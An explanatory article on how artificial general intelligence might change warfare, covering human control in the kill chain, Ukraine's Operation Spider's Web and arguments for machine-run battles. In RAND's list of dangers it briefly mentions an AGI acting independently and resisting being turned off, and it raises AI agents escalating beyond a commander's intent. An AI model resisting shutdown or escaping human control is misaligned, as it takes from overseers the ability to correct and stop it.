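# War with artificial general intelligence: how it might be fought and what humans would still decide

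## What is meant by AGI, human-machine teaming and the decision loop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly every cognitive task at least as well as people can. Officers, strategists and arms-control campaigners disagree about how such systems would change war, and above all about which decisions humans would still make. The idea has long had a military side. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, writing about nanotechnology and international security, described AI "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. METR's *AGI* (2025), a survey of definitions by an organisation that tests AI models, lists his among the early ones.

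Armed forces already use narrower AI. Software sorts surveillance footage and proposes targets, and some drones steer themselves through the last stretch of an attack. Most of the vocabulary in the AGI debate comes from these systems.

### Three definitions of AGI

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, uses the most demanding definition of AGI. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he defines it as models that perform every cognitive task at least as well as humans and keep improving themselves without human involvement. Much of his forecast follows from that definition. If software does every staff job at least as well as the staff and far faster, an officer who stops to check its work only loses time. Lacey concludes that machines must run at least the opening battles.

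Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at Google, uses a much less demanding definition. *Ukraine Just Demonstrated What AGI War Could Look Like* (Law, 2025) defines AGI as advanced AI that can quickly understand, learn and apply knowledge. The definition does not compare AI with human performance or require self-improvement. Such a system could plan truck routes, forge company records and guide drones to their targets, but people would still have to solder detonators, replace swollen batteries and put up antennas. Law therefore forecasts fewer people doing more damage, unlike Lacey, who forecasts a battle too fast for people to direct at all.

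RAND, an American research organisation that advises government, takes a position between them. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI would have human-level or superhuman intelligence "across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Because that does not mean every task, a system could meet this definition and still misread an ambiguous order or fall for a decoy, so Mitre offers no single picture of the battlefield. He names balances that AGI could upset, such as hiding versus finding or precision versus mass, but does not say which way they would tip. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, uses nearly the same definition but adds that a state with AGI would still need to apply it to particular tasks at a bearable cost, and that this would sometimes fail.

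The date of AGI's arrival also depends on the threshold used to define it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while METR's definition requires expert-level automation of the vast majority of non-physical work, including projects that last months. A model could meet one definition years before the other, and two analysts who agreed on all the facts about it could still disagree on whether it was AGI. Mitre and Predd's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* calls the threshold unknown and "potentially unknowable".

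Lacey expects AGI by 2035 even on a cautious reading of the AI companies' forecasts. He writes that a long delay would make little difference to planners, because an AGI specific to warfighting is inevitable anyway. It is odd to describe a general intelligence as specific to one field. His argument seems to depend more on speed and self-improvement than on generality, so it is best tested on those.

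### What general AI agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps and uses tools by itself. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, November 2026) describes how 1,000 agents built by the company Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered them, though they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from an earlier proof. Agents are less consistent on other work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents at OpenAI now complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs, and fail at 75 percent of complex inference coding tasks. The title of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls this unevenness a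 "jagged frontier". After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, but struggle when they must deal with each other as lasting peers with no clear hierarchy. Lacey calls today's AI narrow, which describes targeting software better than it describes these agents. But agents on a battlefield would have nothing like a proof checker to confirm at once whether each step is right.

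### One strike, and where the person stands

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US military commonly lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A strike described in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) shows these steps in practice.

A surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Lipa, a Ukrainian pilot, flew a small quadcopter called a Bumblebee high over the site and turned its camera on one building. His navigator, Bober, compared the image with a digital map and agreed that they had the target. Lipa flipped a switch, and onboard software took over the dive. On the way down the drone lost its radio link with the crew, but it corrected its heading and speed and exploded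 against an outside wall. Another drone filmed the hit, though it was unclear from the footage whether anyone was hurt.

Lipa was *in the loop*, meaning the drone could not strike until a person approved that strike. When a person is *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. When a person is *out of the loop*, nobody approves the strike or can stop it after launch or activation.

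| Step | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find, fix, track | Crew or software locates the warehouse | Software locates it while the crew watches | Software locates it |
| Target | Lipa approves this building | Software selects the building; Lipa can veto | Software selects the building |
| Engage | The drone dives only after his approval | The drone dives unless he stops it | The drone dives and nobody can stop it |
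| Assess | Crew or software checks the result | Crew or software checks the result | Software checks, or nobody does |

Older weapons fit the same scale. *Human-Machine Teaming 2030-2040*, by five students at the US Army War College (Adams, Shuford and colleagues, 2023), classes the Army's artillery data system as in the loop, and the Patriot air-defence missile and the close-in gun that shoots down missiles at short range as on the loop. Air defence moved on the loop first because a person who must authorise every shot at an incoming missile may be too slow. Adams and colleagues think it highly likely, which they define as a 71 to 85 percent chance, that command-and-control software will work mainly on the loop by 2040, though they say they were not experts in the subject.

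A single weapon can change modes in flight. The New York Times watched a test of Underdog, a module that the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes for other firms' drones. The test pilot, Janusz, flew by hand until he had a moving car on his screen, then locked the software onto it and let go of the controller. The drone dived at the car. At the last moment he took back control, climbed away and repeated the run. He was in the loop when he approved the target and on the loop during the dive. If a jammer had cut the link halfway down, nobody could have called off the attack, which was the situation Lipa faced at Borysivka.

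So "in the loop" describes a moment in an attack better than it describes a weapon. A rule that requires human control has to specify whether a person needs that control only when choosing the target or until impact. Lipa's Bumblebee would meet only the looser requirement. It also wasn't an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because such a weapon both selects and attacks targets once someone has activated it, and Lipa had selected the building himself. Some drones in Ukraine can already identify targets at the end of a flight without human help, though CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* still describes human oversight as critical in decisions to engage.

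### Two kinds of human-machine teaming

Human-machine teaming means people and partly independent machines or software agents share one military task. Adams and colleagues found no published Pentagon definition of the term in 2023. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) applies it to two arrangements that have little in common day to day.

In one form of human-machine teaming, a person directs machines that move. The usual example is the "loyal wingman", a cheaper uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a crewed fighter to scout, jam, strike or draw fire. The fighter's pilot assigns tasks to a handful of these aircraft, which do much of their own flying.

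In the other kind of human-machine teaming, staff work with software that has no physical body. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, detects and tags objects in imagery so that analysts know where to look. Such software can also help write plans. In war games at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting, officers have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to lay out subjects such as a region's economic ties, then used the results to refine their courses of action. According to the Atlantic Council, the overwhelming majority of human interactions with AI agents are of this kind, although uncrewed wingmen and drone swarms get most of the attention.

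The two arrangements go wrong in different ways. A wingman that errs may hit the wrong target, and someone may see it happen. When analytic software errs, it puts a wrong entry on a target list, an officer approves the entry, and a crew fires an ordinary missile that works as intended. Each such strike has a human in the loop, but how much of the decision the officer made depends on the time and information available, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

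AI agents blur the line between planning an operation and carrying it out, since one agent could draft a plan and task the drones that execute it. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, describes an "agentic warfighter" as a model combined with "scaffolding" (tools, memory and planning loops) and a commander's intent. It argues that an order does not make an agent answerable, as it would a human subordinate, so the commander must own every authority and risk.

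### Speed, jamming and orders

Arguments for taking people out of the loop usually start from the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A fighter pilot sees another aircraft, works out what it is doing, picks a manoeuvre and flies it, then has to look again because the situation has changed. The side that completes the cycle faster acts on more recent information, while the slower side responds to a situation that has already changed. Boyd's cycle applies to any contested decision, up to the movement of whole armies, whereas the kill chain follows a single target. Computers clearly speed up observing, but there is a dispute over orienting and deciding, which Lacey expects networked machines to finish in microseconds. Drones and missiles will still take seconds, minutes or hours to arrive, so the time available for a human decision would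 vary greatly between kinds of fight.

Jamming is a more mundane reason for autonomy. A jammer floods the radio frequencies that carry a drone's controls and video, so the pilot loses the picture, the steering or both. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones at Borysivka before Lipa's turn. Terminal guidance avoids the problem by using onboard software to finish the attack without the pilot. A fibre-optic cable between pilot and drone also avoids it while keeping the pilot in control, so jamming alone does not determine how much autonomy an army needs.

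A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own pilot. Lacey cites a finding by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that one person could control 110 drones 97 percent of the time. "Control" here must mean giving the group tasks and watching for trouble, since one person could hardly fly 110 drones at once. That puts the person on the loop for most of what any one drone does.

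Armies have long directed subordinates they cannot watch by giving them a commander's intent, which states the purpose and limits of an operation so that they can act sensibly when the plan fails. Suppose a lieutenant is ordered to hold a bridge until the brigade has crossed, and not to shell the village beside it. If the enemy comes by another road and the radio is dead, a lieutenant who knows why the bridge matters can improvise. Mission command is a style of leadership based on this idea, in which senior leaders set goals and local units decide how to reach them.

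AGI could make command more centralised or less. A headquarters with enough machine intelligence might try to direct every platoon, or each platoon might carry enough of its own to need little direction. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* treats centralised versus decentralised command as one of its four competitions. Mission command relies on subordinates to fill in much that nobody wrote down, including moral limits, and an AI agent might not do this.

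### Four views and what divides them

Law fears that AGI would let a handful of people mount covert attacks as large as one that recently took Ukraine's security service eighteen months to prepare. Lacey argues that once a war between AGI-equipped militaries starts, a side that keeps people in or on the loop will lose, so humans must write their decisions into orders beforehand. The Atlantic Council and War on the Rocks expect commanders and AI systems to fight as a team, with people at its centre and accountable for its actions. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, calls the autonomous selection of targets "a moral line that should not be crossed", and those who share his view want a person to decide each use of force.

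Asaro's objection would stand even if the machines were accurate. The other three views depend much more on questions of fact:

- Do jamming and speed really force people out of the loop, or only out of the last few seconds of an attack?
- Does a person working with a capable machine do better than the machine alone?
- When software proposes the targets, which errors does human approval catch?
- Would AI agents keep to a commander's intent, limits included, or would they escalate?
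- Can better planning make up for a shortage of drones, for an enemy's deceptions and for broken supply lines?
- Would states and companies keep to limits on these weapons while they suspected their rivals of ignoring them?

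## The view that AGI would let a few people plan large covert attacks

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and set several strategic bombers on fire. They were first-person-view (FPV) drones, small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Harry Law argued in TIME magazine that the attack, Operation Spider's Web, previewed how armies and smaller groups would use AGI. People did most of the work in the 2025 attack, so his argument depends on how much of that work a machine could have done.

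### Eighteen months of preparation

Most public knowledge of the preparation comes from the SBU itself and from a Wall Street Journal investigation of December 2025. According to a summary of that investigation by the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva, *Ukrainian operation "Spiderweb" could have failed at the last minute*, the operation began in autumn 2023 with a call from President Volodymyr Zelensky to Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU. Russian aircraft were firing missiles at Ukrainian cities from beyond the reach of Ukraine's air defences, and Ukraine was short of interceptors, so the SBU looked for a way to hit the aircraft on the ground. It first considered having agents launch drones from secluded places near the bases. According to Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, the SBU and Zelensky dropped that idea because it would not do enough damage. The new plan was to hide the drones under the roofs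 of prefabricated wooden cabins and send the cabins across Russia as ordinary freight.

The SBU gave the work inside Russia to Artem and Kateryna Tymofeyev, a former DJ and a tattoo artist who had lived in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk since 2018. They took lie-detector tests in Ukraine and learned to assemble the equipment. Russia's security service, the FSB, questioned them for three hours on their way back. Artem then registered a logistics company, rented a warehouse near the local FSB office and interviewed about 20 drivers, whom the SBU also secretly vetted. Russian media date the company to October 2024 and its lorries to December. Once the smuggled parts arrived, the couple built about 150 drones and eight cabins in roughly a week, as Kohanets describes in *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU's Operation Spiderweb*.

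The drivers believed they had found an ordinary haulage job. One driver's wife told the Russian outlet Mediazona that he and a colleague had been on a salary for two months, repairing the used lorries before their first trip (*Caught in the web*, 2025). Espreso (2025) reports that everything was ready by the end of April for a strike on 9 May. But several drivers went on drinking binges over Easter and the May holidays. "One driver was missing, then another," Maliuk recalled in an interview that Euromaidan Press covered in *Russian Easter vodka binges delayed Ukraine's covert bomber-killing drone strike, SBU reveals* (2025). The lorries left between 23 and 26 May.

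About 290 kilometres into one journey, a cabin roof came off and the driver found the drones. He phoned Tymofeyev in a panic. Maliuk made up a story, and Tymofeyev told the driver that the cabin was for hunters and the drones tracked wildlife. The driver believed him, got a local tractor driver to help refit the roof, and drove on. In an earlier account, Maliuk himself said the roof opened because someone pressed the wrong button. Another lorry, bound for the Ukrainka air base in the Far East, developed an electrical fault, caught fire and exploded, killing its driver, Vasily Pytikov.

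On the morning of 1 June, Maliuk told the pilots, in a control room in Ukraine, what they would attack. The SBU opened the roofs remotely and the drones flew at four bases: Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, and Ivanovo and Dyagilevo in central Russia. The Tymofeyevs had already crossed into Kazakhstan. The FSB arrested the four surviving drivers, who spent over a year in detention on terrorism charges. A Moscow court released them in September 2026 after prosecutors conceded that the evidence was insufficient, but investigators have kept the case open, according to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026).

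### How many aircraft the drones hit

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) says it hit 41 aircraft. In the English text of *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'*, it says most of them were beyond repair, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Security Service posts video of Operation Spider's Web* (2025) quotes it as claiming this only of "a significant number". Zelensky put the share beyond repair at half, according to Daily Sabah. American officials gave much lower numbers in Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), as did a German general quoted by StratNews Global in *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers*. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the aircraft were "not destroyed but damaged", The Moscow Times (2025) reported.

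| Who counted | Hit or damaged | Destroyed or beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | "Most" or "a significant number" |
| Zelensky | 41 | About half |
| US officials | Up to 20 | Around 10 |
| NATO, as Mediazona reports it | No figure | 10 to 13 |
| German general | More than a dozen | No figure |
| Russian officials | "Several" caught fire | None |

Satellite pictures support the Western range. Kohanets cites imagery of at least 13 aircraft destroyed or badly damaged, and the Arms Control Association, in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, puts the number destroyed at about a dozen. The SBU replies that Russia quickly parked intact aircraft where damaged ones had stood. That could hide some losses, but Russia would have had to hide a great many to explain the gap between the SBU's count and the Western range.

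Ukraine's claim to have struck 34 percent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers is also hard to reconcile with a count by Janes, a defence intelligence company, which put the fleet at 129 bombers before the attack. The 41 aircraft Ukraine said it hit would be 32 percent of that fleet, and they included transport and radar planes that carry no cruise missiles. The SBU may have left bombers that could no longer fly out of its fleet total. A dozen aircraft would be about 9 percent of the Janes count, close to the German estimate of a tenth.

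### What the software did and what the pilots did

The SBU said it had combined AI algorithms with manual control. Some drones lost their signal and switched to a route planned in advance, and the warheads went off automatically on contact with the target. Neither function requires a machine to choose what to attack. A drone can follow a stored route without recognising anything along it, and impact fuses are much older than AI.

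Kateryna Bondar concludes in CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* that people flew the drones remotely while an autopilot kept them steady during delays in the link. She thinks image-recognition software probably helped the pilots find weak points on the bombers, since SBU teams had reportedly studied the same types of aircraft in Ukrainian museums. But she found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an AI-assisted strike on its own.

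James and Brahimi go much further in *How AI with 'nurtured consciousness' could transform warfare*, writing that Russian jammers knocked out the drones' links and that "backup AI targeting" took over. The SBU's statement supports the claim of lost signals but mentions only a change of route. James also runs a firm that invests in military AI companies, which is a reason to want more evidence for the claim. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, found that Russian and Ukrainian drones with machine vision could lock onto a target's image but could not yet tell targets apart without human help.

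The pilots' role is much clearer. Zelensky said that every drone had its own pilot. The pilots had trained for months without knowing the target, and on the day Maliuk showed them maps of the airfields and diagrams of where each type of aircraft was weakest. So in most of these attacks a person was in the loop until very late. A drone that permanently lost its link and kept flying would have had no person in the loop from then on, but the SBU didn't say how many drones did this.

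### Law's argument

Law divides the operation into logistics to deliver the drones, deception to keep them hidden, and coordination to fly dozens of them at once. He argues that AGI would speed up all three. It could plan and time the movement of cargo better than any human team. It could invent a company, with all the paperwork of a real one, and mislead the systems guards rely on. During the attack, it could fly the drones as a swarm that reacts together to the defences, so the attacker would no longer need a pilot for each drone.

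This view rests on Law's more general claim that power goes to whoever can "orchestrate complexity faster than the adversary can comprehend it". Spider's Web used cheap drones, but it was difficult because many things had to go right in the right order, in several places, without anyone noticing. If AGI makes that kind of organising easy, more people can attempt such attacks. In Law's best case they happen only slightly faster. In his worst case a handful of people could mount one "orders of magnitude faster", and he has rogue actors in mind as well as great powers. He concludes that the hardware for an AGI warfighter is ready and only the software is missing.

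Bondar's analysis partly supports him. She says the drones cost $600 to $1,000 each and attributes the result more to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics than to new technology. She also warns that cheap drones and free software will attract non-state groups. If organisation was the hard part in 2025, a machine that could do it would matter a great deal.

### The limits Law grants

Law accepts that people would still do the assembly, maintenance and installation work. Robots could do some of the assembly, but people would have to set them up first, and whoever looks after the stored drones would have to come and go without attracting attention. Law is not very troubled by this, because he would "never bet against the machine" finding a way round a problem.

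But all of these limits are physical, which fits badly with his conclusion that only software is missing. The Tymofeyevs had lived in Chelyabinsk for years, Artem's father owned a flour mill there, and they had given the SBU reason to trust them. An AGI could have written their instructions, but it could not have supplied people like them. Law could point out that the five drivers also did essential work, and that they needed no loyalty to Ukraine because they did not know what they were carrying. But the drivers were also the part of the plan that failed most often.

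Even without AGI, the SBU had very few people inside Russia. Most of the staff were in Ukraine, including the pilots, the engineers, and the officers who guided the couple over video. AGI would be most likely to replace these people. Since a state has such staff anyway and a small group doesn't, the group would gain much more from AGI than the SBU would have. This makes Law's worry about rogue actors more convincing than his suggestion that states would be transformed, provided that the group can also find people like the Tymofeyevs to work inside the target country.

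### Which months were spent on thinking

Zelensky said the preparation took "a year, six months, and nine days", so it began in late November 2023. If the Russian reports about the logistics company are right, the company opened roughly ten months into the preparation, with about eight months left.

Better planning by an AGI would have removed little of the work and delay in those last eight months. The company had to acquire lorries and the drivers had to repair them. The assembly took a week, the May holidays delayed the operation by a month, and the lorries then needed about another week to reach the bases. Maliuk has described getting equipment under sanctions into Russia as "nine circles of hell", in the Security Service of Ukraine's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*, and he gives corrupt Russian customs officials much of the credit for its arrival.

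The SBU probably did most of the thinking in the first ten months, when it presumably rejected its first plan, designed the drones and cabins, and looked for agents. But engineers also had to build and test the designs, and the published accounts do not say how long each task took. Even if an AGI had cut all ten months to nothing, the operation would still have taken eight months. That would have made it a little over twice as fast, not orders of magnitude faster.

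This estimate may understate the effect for two reasons. The pilots trained for months while the other work went on, and software that could fly the drones would make that training unnecessary. An AGI planner that was cheap to run could also prepare many operations at once, though each would still take nearly as long as before. For a defender, that could be worse than a single attack arriving early.

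The lorry that lost its roof is a good test because the officers in Kyiv had to think quickly. A language model could have written Maliuk's story about wildlife in seconds. But the officers worried that the FSB might be watching the driver, or that he might tell his wife, who might tell her friends. They had no way to find out, and a more intelligent planner with the same information would have had to wait too.

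### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre's testimony for RAND offers a broader list of dangers against which to set this case. Mitre described five hard problems that AGI poses for national security:

1. *Wonder weapons.* AGI might suddenly give one side a decisive weapon. His example is a first cyber strike so complete that the victim cannot strike back.
2. *Systemic shifts.* AGI might change the balances on which military power rests, such as hiding versus finding. Mitre expects the states that adopt it well to gain more than the state that invents it.
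3. *Empowered nonexperts.* AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" that guides people without training towards dangerous weapons.
4. *Artificial entities.* AGI might act with enough independence to count as an actor in its own right, and might resist being turned off.
5. *Instability.* The race for AGI might itself bring on a war, because a state that believes its rival is about to win may attack first.

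Spider's Web best illustrates a systemic shift. The SBU hid its preparations from the FSB for a year and a half, working partly from premises near an FSB office, and then used cheap drones to destroy bombers that Russia can no longer build. The advantage came from using ordinary parts in a new way, which fits Mitre's point about adoption. But the shift happened without AGI. An AGI that could invent a convincing freight company might also help an investigator spot a fake one, so we can't tell from this case whether AGI would favour the side that hides.

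Law's handful of attackers sounds most like Mitre's empowered nonexperts, but the people who ran Spider's Web were professionals backed by a state. Mitre is also thinking mainly of malware and weapons of mass destruction, and he adds that knowing how to build such a weapon "is, of course, not the same as actually building it". Spider's Web is good evidence for this, because the SBU still had a lot of work to do once it had a plan.

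The strike had a limited effect. By Western counts, Russia lost about a tenth of its bombers, and within a week Ukraine's air force reported that a Russian Tu-160 bomber had taken part in another missile attack. The strike also did not involve artificial entities, since none of the software used had aims of its own.

It is harder to say whether the attack was an example of instability. Mitre uses the term for a race between states to build AGI, which had nothing to do with this attack. But the bombers belonged to Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia responded by urging the United States and Britain to restrain Ukraine. The United States said it had received no warning of the attack. Ukraine announced that it was responsible, so everybody knew who had done it. If a small group could stage such an attack anonymously, a nuclear power would have to guess whom to blame.

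### How defenders responded

Russia moved its bombers and began to build shelters. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that many went to the Far East, mainly to Ukrainka, the base that escaped because Pytikov's lorry caught fire. Others went as far as Kamchatka. Satellite images from July 2025 showed new bunkers at Khalino in western Russia and construction at Saki in occupied Crimea, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases* (2025). Bombers need more space and larger crews than fighters, which makes them much harder to shelter or disperse, but TWZ, a defence news site, reports that Russia has begun building huge shelters for them. Military aircraft have also appeared at civilian airports, including four Tu-160s at Zhukovsky near Moscow, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia hides military aircraft at civilian airports* (2026).

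A concrete roof stops a small drone whether a person or an AGI planned the attack, and the other measures don't depend on the planner either. Russia also controlled part of Law's "hardware", since the plan needed bombers standing in the open within a short flight of a public road. But building concrete shelters takes far longer than revising a plan, so a fast planner would have time to look for a base without them.

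The United States found that some of its own bases were exposed. Ten days after the strike, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that cheap drones with small explosives "represent a new threat", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Experts Warn of Pacific Threats*. The Pentagon's inspector general later blamed confused rules more than missing equipment. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, gives the example of Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, which trains F-35 pilots but was not on the list of sites entitled to protection against drones. A new counter-drone task force clarified the policy and made just over $30 million in rapid purchases in its first six months, according to the US Air Force's Air University.

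The 2026 war on Iran brought much more money. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April that the task force had committed $350 million in about thirty days to support the war. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that the US should have taken Spider's Web as a warning. It says the US Air Force had for decades considered aircraft shelters a poor investment and entered the war without them.

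## The view that machines must run the fighting once war starts

The attackers Law describes spend months preparing and then strike once. James Lacey is more concerned with what follows a first strike, when two states that both have AGI go to war. In his Small Wars Journal article, he expects AI to control military operations entirely, "at least in the most crucial and decisive early engagements". He argues that any side that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. He thinks most analysts of drone warfare are preparing for the last war with slightly more drones.

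### The argument from tempo

Lacey's argument has three premises. The side that acts faster wins the opening battles, machines can act faster than people can think, and a side that waits for a person to decide is slower than an enemy that doesn't. If all three hold, the fear that the other side will adopt machine command is enough to make each state adopt it, even if neither wants to.

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes a narrower version of this argument. If a person must approve the "decide" step of the OODA loop, the whole loop runs at human speed, however fast the other steps are, while an enemy that removes the person runs it at machine speed. But the article applies this only where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and it says people should keep making most other decisions.

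The number of decisions matters as well as their speed. An officer who needs 30 seconds to judge each attack would take more than 83 hours to approve one attack by each drone in a swarm of 10,000. An essay in War Room (2024), the US Army War College's online journal, argues that even if people are better decision-makers than machines, AI-enabled kill chains will create conditions in which people decide badly. So Lacey only has to show that AGI can make good enough decisions in time, not that it has better judgement than a general.

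Lacey also gives a reason why a small delay might grow. The AGI he imagines would improve itself during the fight by studying what worked, examining millions of alternatives and reprogramming itself for the next phase. He thinks it might be ten times better at fighting by the end of the first day than at the start, so a side that fell behind early would face a much more capable enemy later that day.

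### How the first battles would unfold

Lacey asks only that readers find his scenario plausible. He compares it to the work of Jan Bloch, who around the turn of the twentieth century predicted trench warfare and mass slaughter. Soldiers dismissed Bloch as a fantasist.

In the first seconds, millions of AI agents, mostly out of sight, defend their own side's data systems and attack the enemy's. They exploit known weaknesses, look for new ones, close compromised nodes and reroute important traffic. Satellites defend themselves, attack enemy satellites and rearrange themselves to make up for losses.

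Meanwhile thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, probe the enemy in the air, at sea and on land. Some drones are there only to be shot down and report what hit them, where it was and how it found them. Others loiter and scout, and attack if they see an opportunity that may be gone before the next swarms arrive.

Assault swarms then use this information to attack the most valuable targets. Supporting swarms blind enemy sensors, protect the attackers, check the damage and strike again. Others open corridors for missiles and aircraft, which can do far more damage than drones. Lacey expects the enemy to destroy the first few million drones and the next few million to follow close behind. By his figures, such an attack could use up about as many drones as Ukraine makes in a year, though he thinks American industry could produce hundreds of millions.

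Every swarm has command agents, which coordinate with other swarms and report to tactical, operational and strategic agents above them. Some run on computers far from the fighting, while others travel with the drones in case communications fail. A higher agent can overrule a lower one. In Lacey's example, a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first. A tactical agent reassigns some of the other 9,000. If the enemy destroys the whole swarm, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere. If losses in the Taiwan Strait become too heavy, operational agents may bring in forces from other regions or abandon operations in the Strait.

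Lacey allows AI agents to decide both to move drones from one target to another and to abandon the Taiwan Strait, as long as they stay within the commander's intent. A junior officer might make the first decision today, but a president would expect to make the second, because abandoning the strait could mean abandoning Taiwan.

### The last human order

If people can't follow the fighting, they can only shape it beforehand. In Lacey's scheme, every agent works from the commander's intent throughout the war, which is why he calls that intent "humanity's last order". He expects it to be tens of thousands of pages long, with any moral limits written in, because an AGI would have none of its own.

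Teams of people and AI systems would write this document in peacetime. They would run thousands of simulations, and the AI would offer the most promising options to staff officers. The officers would revise the plan as weapons and enemies changed, and it would become final only when fighting started. Machines would therefore play a large part in the last human order, because the officers would be choosing among options that software had already filtered.

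Lacey concludes that officers will need to understand war better than any previous staff did. The first battles would end too quickly for them to learn from. They would also have to know enough about AI to write instructions that a machine would not misinterpret.

Lacey leaves two other matters to people. One is the decision to start a war, because false alarms have already brought the world close to nuclear war. The other is holding ground. The loser of the opening battles may refuse to accept defeat, or both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins. In either case, soldiers would have to fight on land, with AGI's help. He quotes the historian T. R. Fehrenbach, who wrote of the Korean War that a country can bomb a place forever but must send soldiers if it wants to keep it.

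### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, described much of this in their 2017 article *On Hyperwar*. They defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, as quoted in American Security Project's *Hyperwar*. The loop would then take almost no time. An extract from their writing in the magazine *FORCE* adds that AI would let a military take many actions at once.

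*AI is Shaping the Future of War* (Husain, 2021) explains how speed could produce victory. Military planners already use calculators that compare the strength of two forces. Husain imagines dividing the battlefield into a grid and comparing the forces in every square. A hypersonic missile could affect many squares within minutes, while a tank could affect only a few. An AI would keep recalculating and look for the moves that did the most damage with the smallest losses. No commander could process thousands of these changing comparisons, so a small force directed by AI could outnumber a larger one wherever it mattered. However, the method depends on knowing what is in each square, which an enemy would try hard to hide. Husain also had a commercial interest in the idea, since his company, SparkCognition, had worked on AI for air combat.

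Some Chinese officers had a similar idea at about the same time. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 study for CNAS, Elsa Kania reported that they expected combat to reach a point where human thought could no longer keep up. Paul Scharre's *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, quotes one of them, Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college, who wrote that the human brain would have to "give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

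Lacey also uses the phrase "battlefield singularity", but he goes further than the writers Kania described, who still put people on the loop as planners and commanders with ultimate authority. Some Chinese writing also warned that AI was not "all powerful". Kania found no official Chinese military strategy for AI at the time. She traced much of the excitement to the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. One Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander, although Go players, unlike commanders, can see the whole board and cannot jam each other's moves.

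Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, treated the singularity as a danger. He pointed out that military squads and sports teams are about the same size because people can't coordinate many independent partners at once. AI could coordinate thousands, and commanders might gradually hand over more of the fighting to it. People might then choose to start a war but be unable to control its escalation or end it when they wanted. He thought this was unlikely in the near or medium term, and he expected that swarming across a whole battlefield was probably decades away, if it came at all.

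Lacey treats much the same future as a planning assumption for the 2030s, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a reason to doubt that date. It finds that AI is playing a growing part in US decision support and intelligence analysis, but that wider adoption could be harder, especially for physical autonomous systems. Software able to command Lacey's swarms might therefore exist well before the swarms are built.

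### Scale AI's alternative

Lacey thinks only one major paper, Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), comes close to capturing the size of the change, but he rejects its main recommendation that commanders move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop". AI agents would interpret events and propose options, while people would set the intent, apply judgement and take responsibility for the risk. The company accepts that drones cut off from all communication would have to act alone.

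Scale AI would vary machines' freedom by mission, and they could have a lot when an action is urgent, tightly limited or largely reversible. A person would probably have to decide on attacks against individuals, operations in cities and anything that might escalate the war, "even at some cost in tempo". Lacey replies that in a war between two AGI-equipped militaries, the side that accepted a slower tempo would have its forces shattered.

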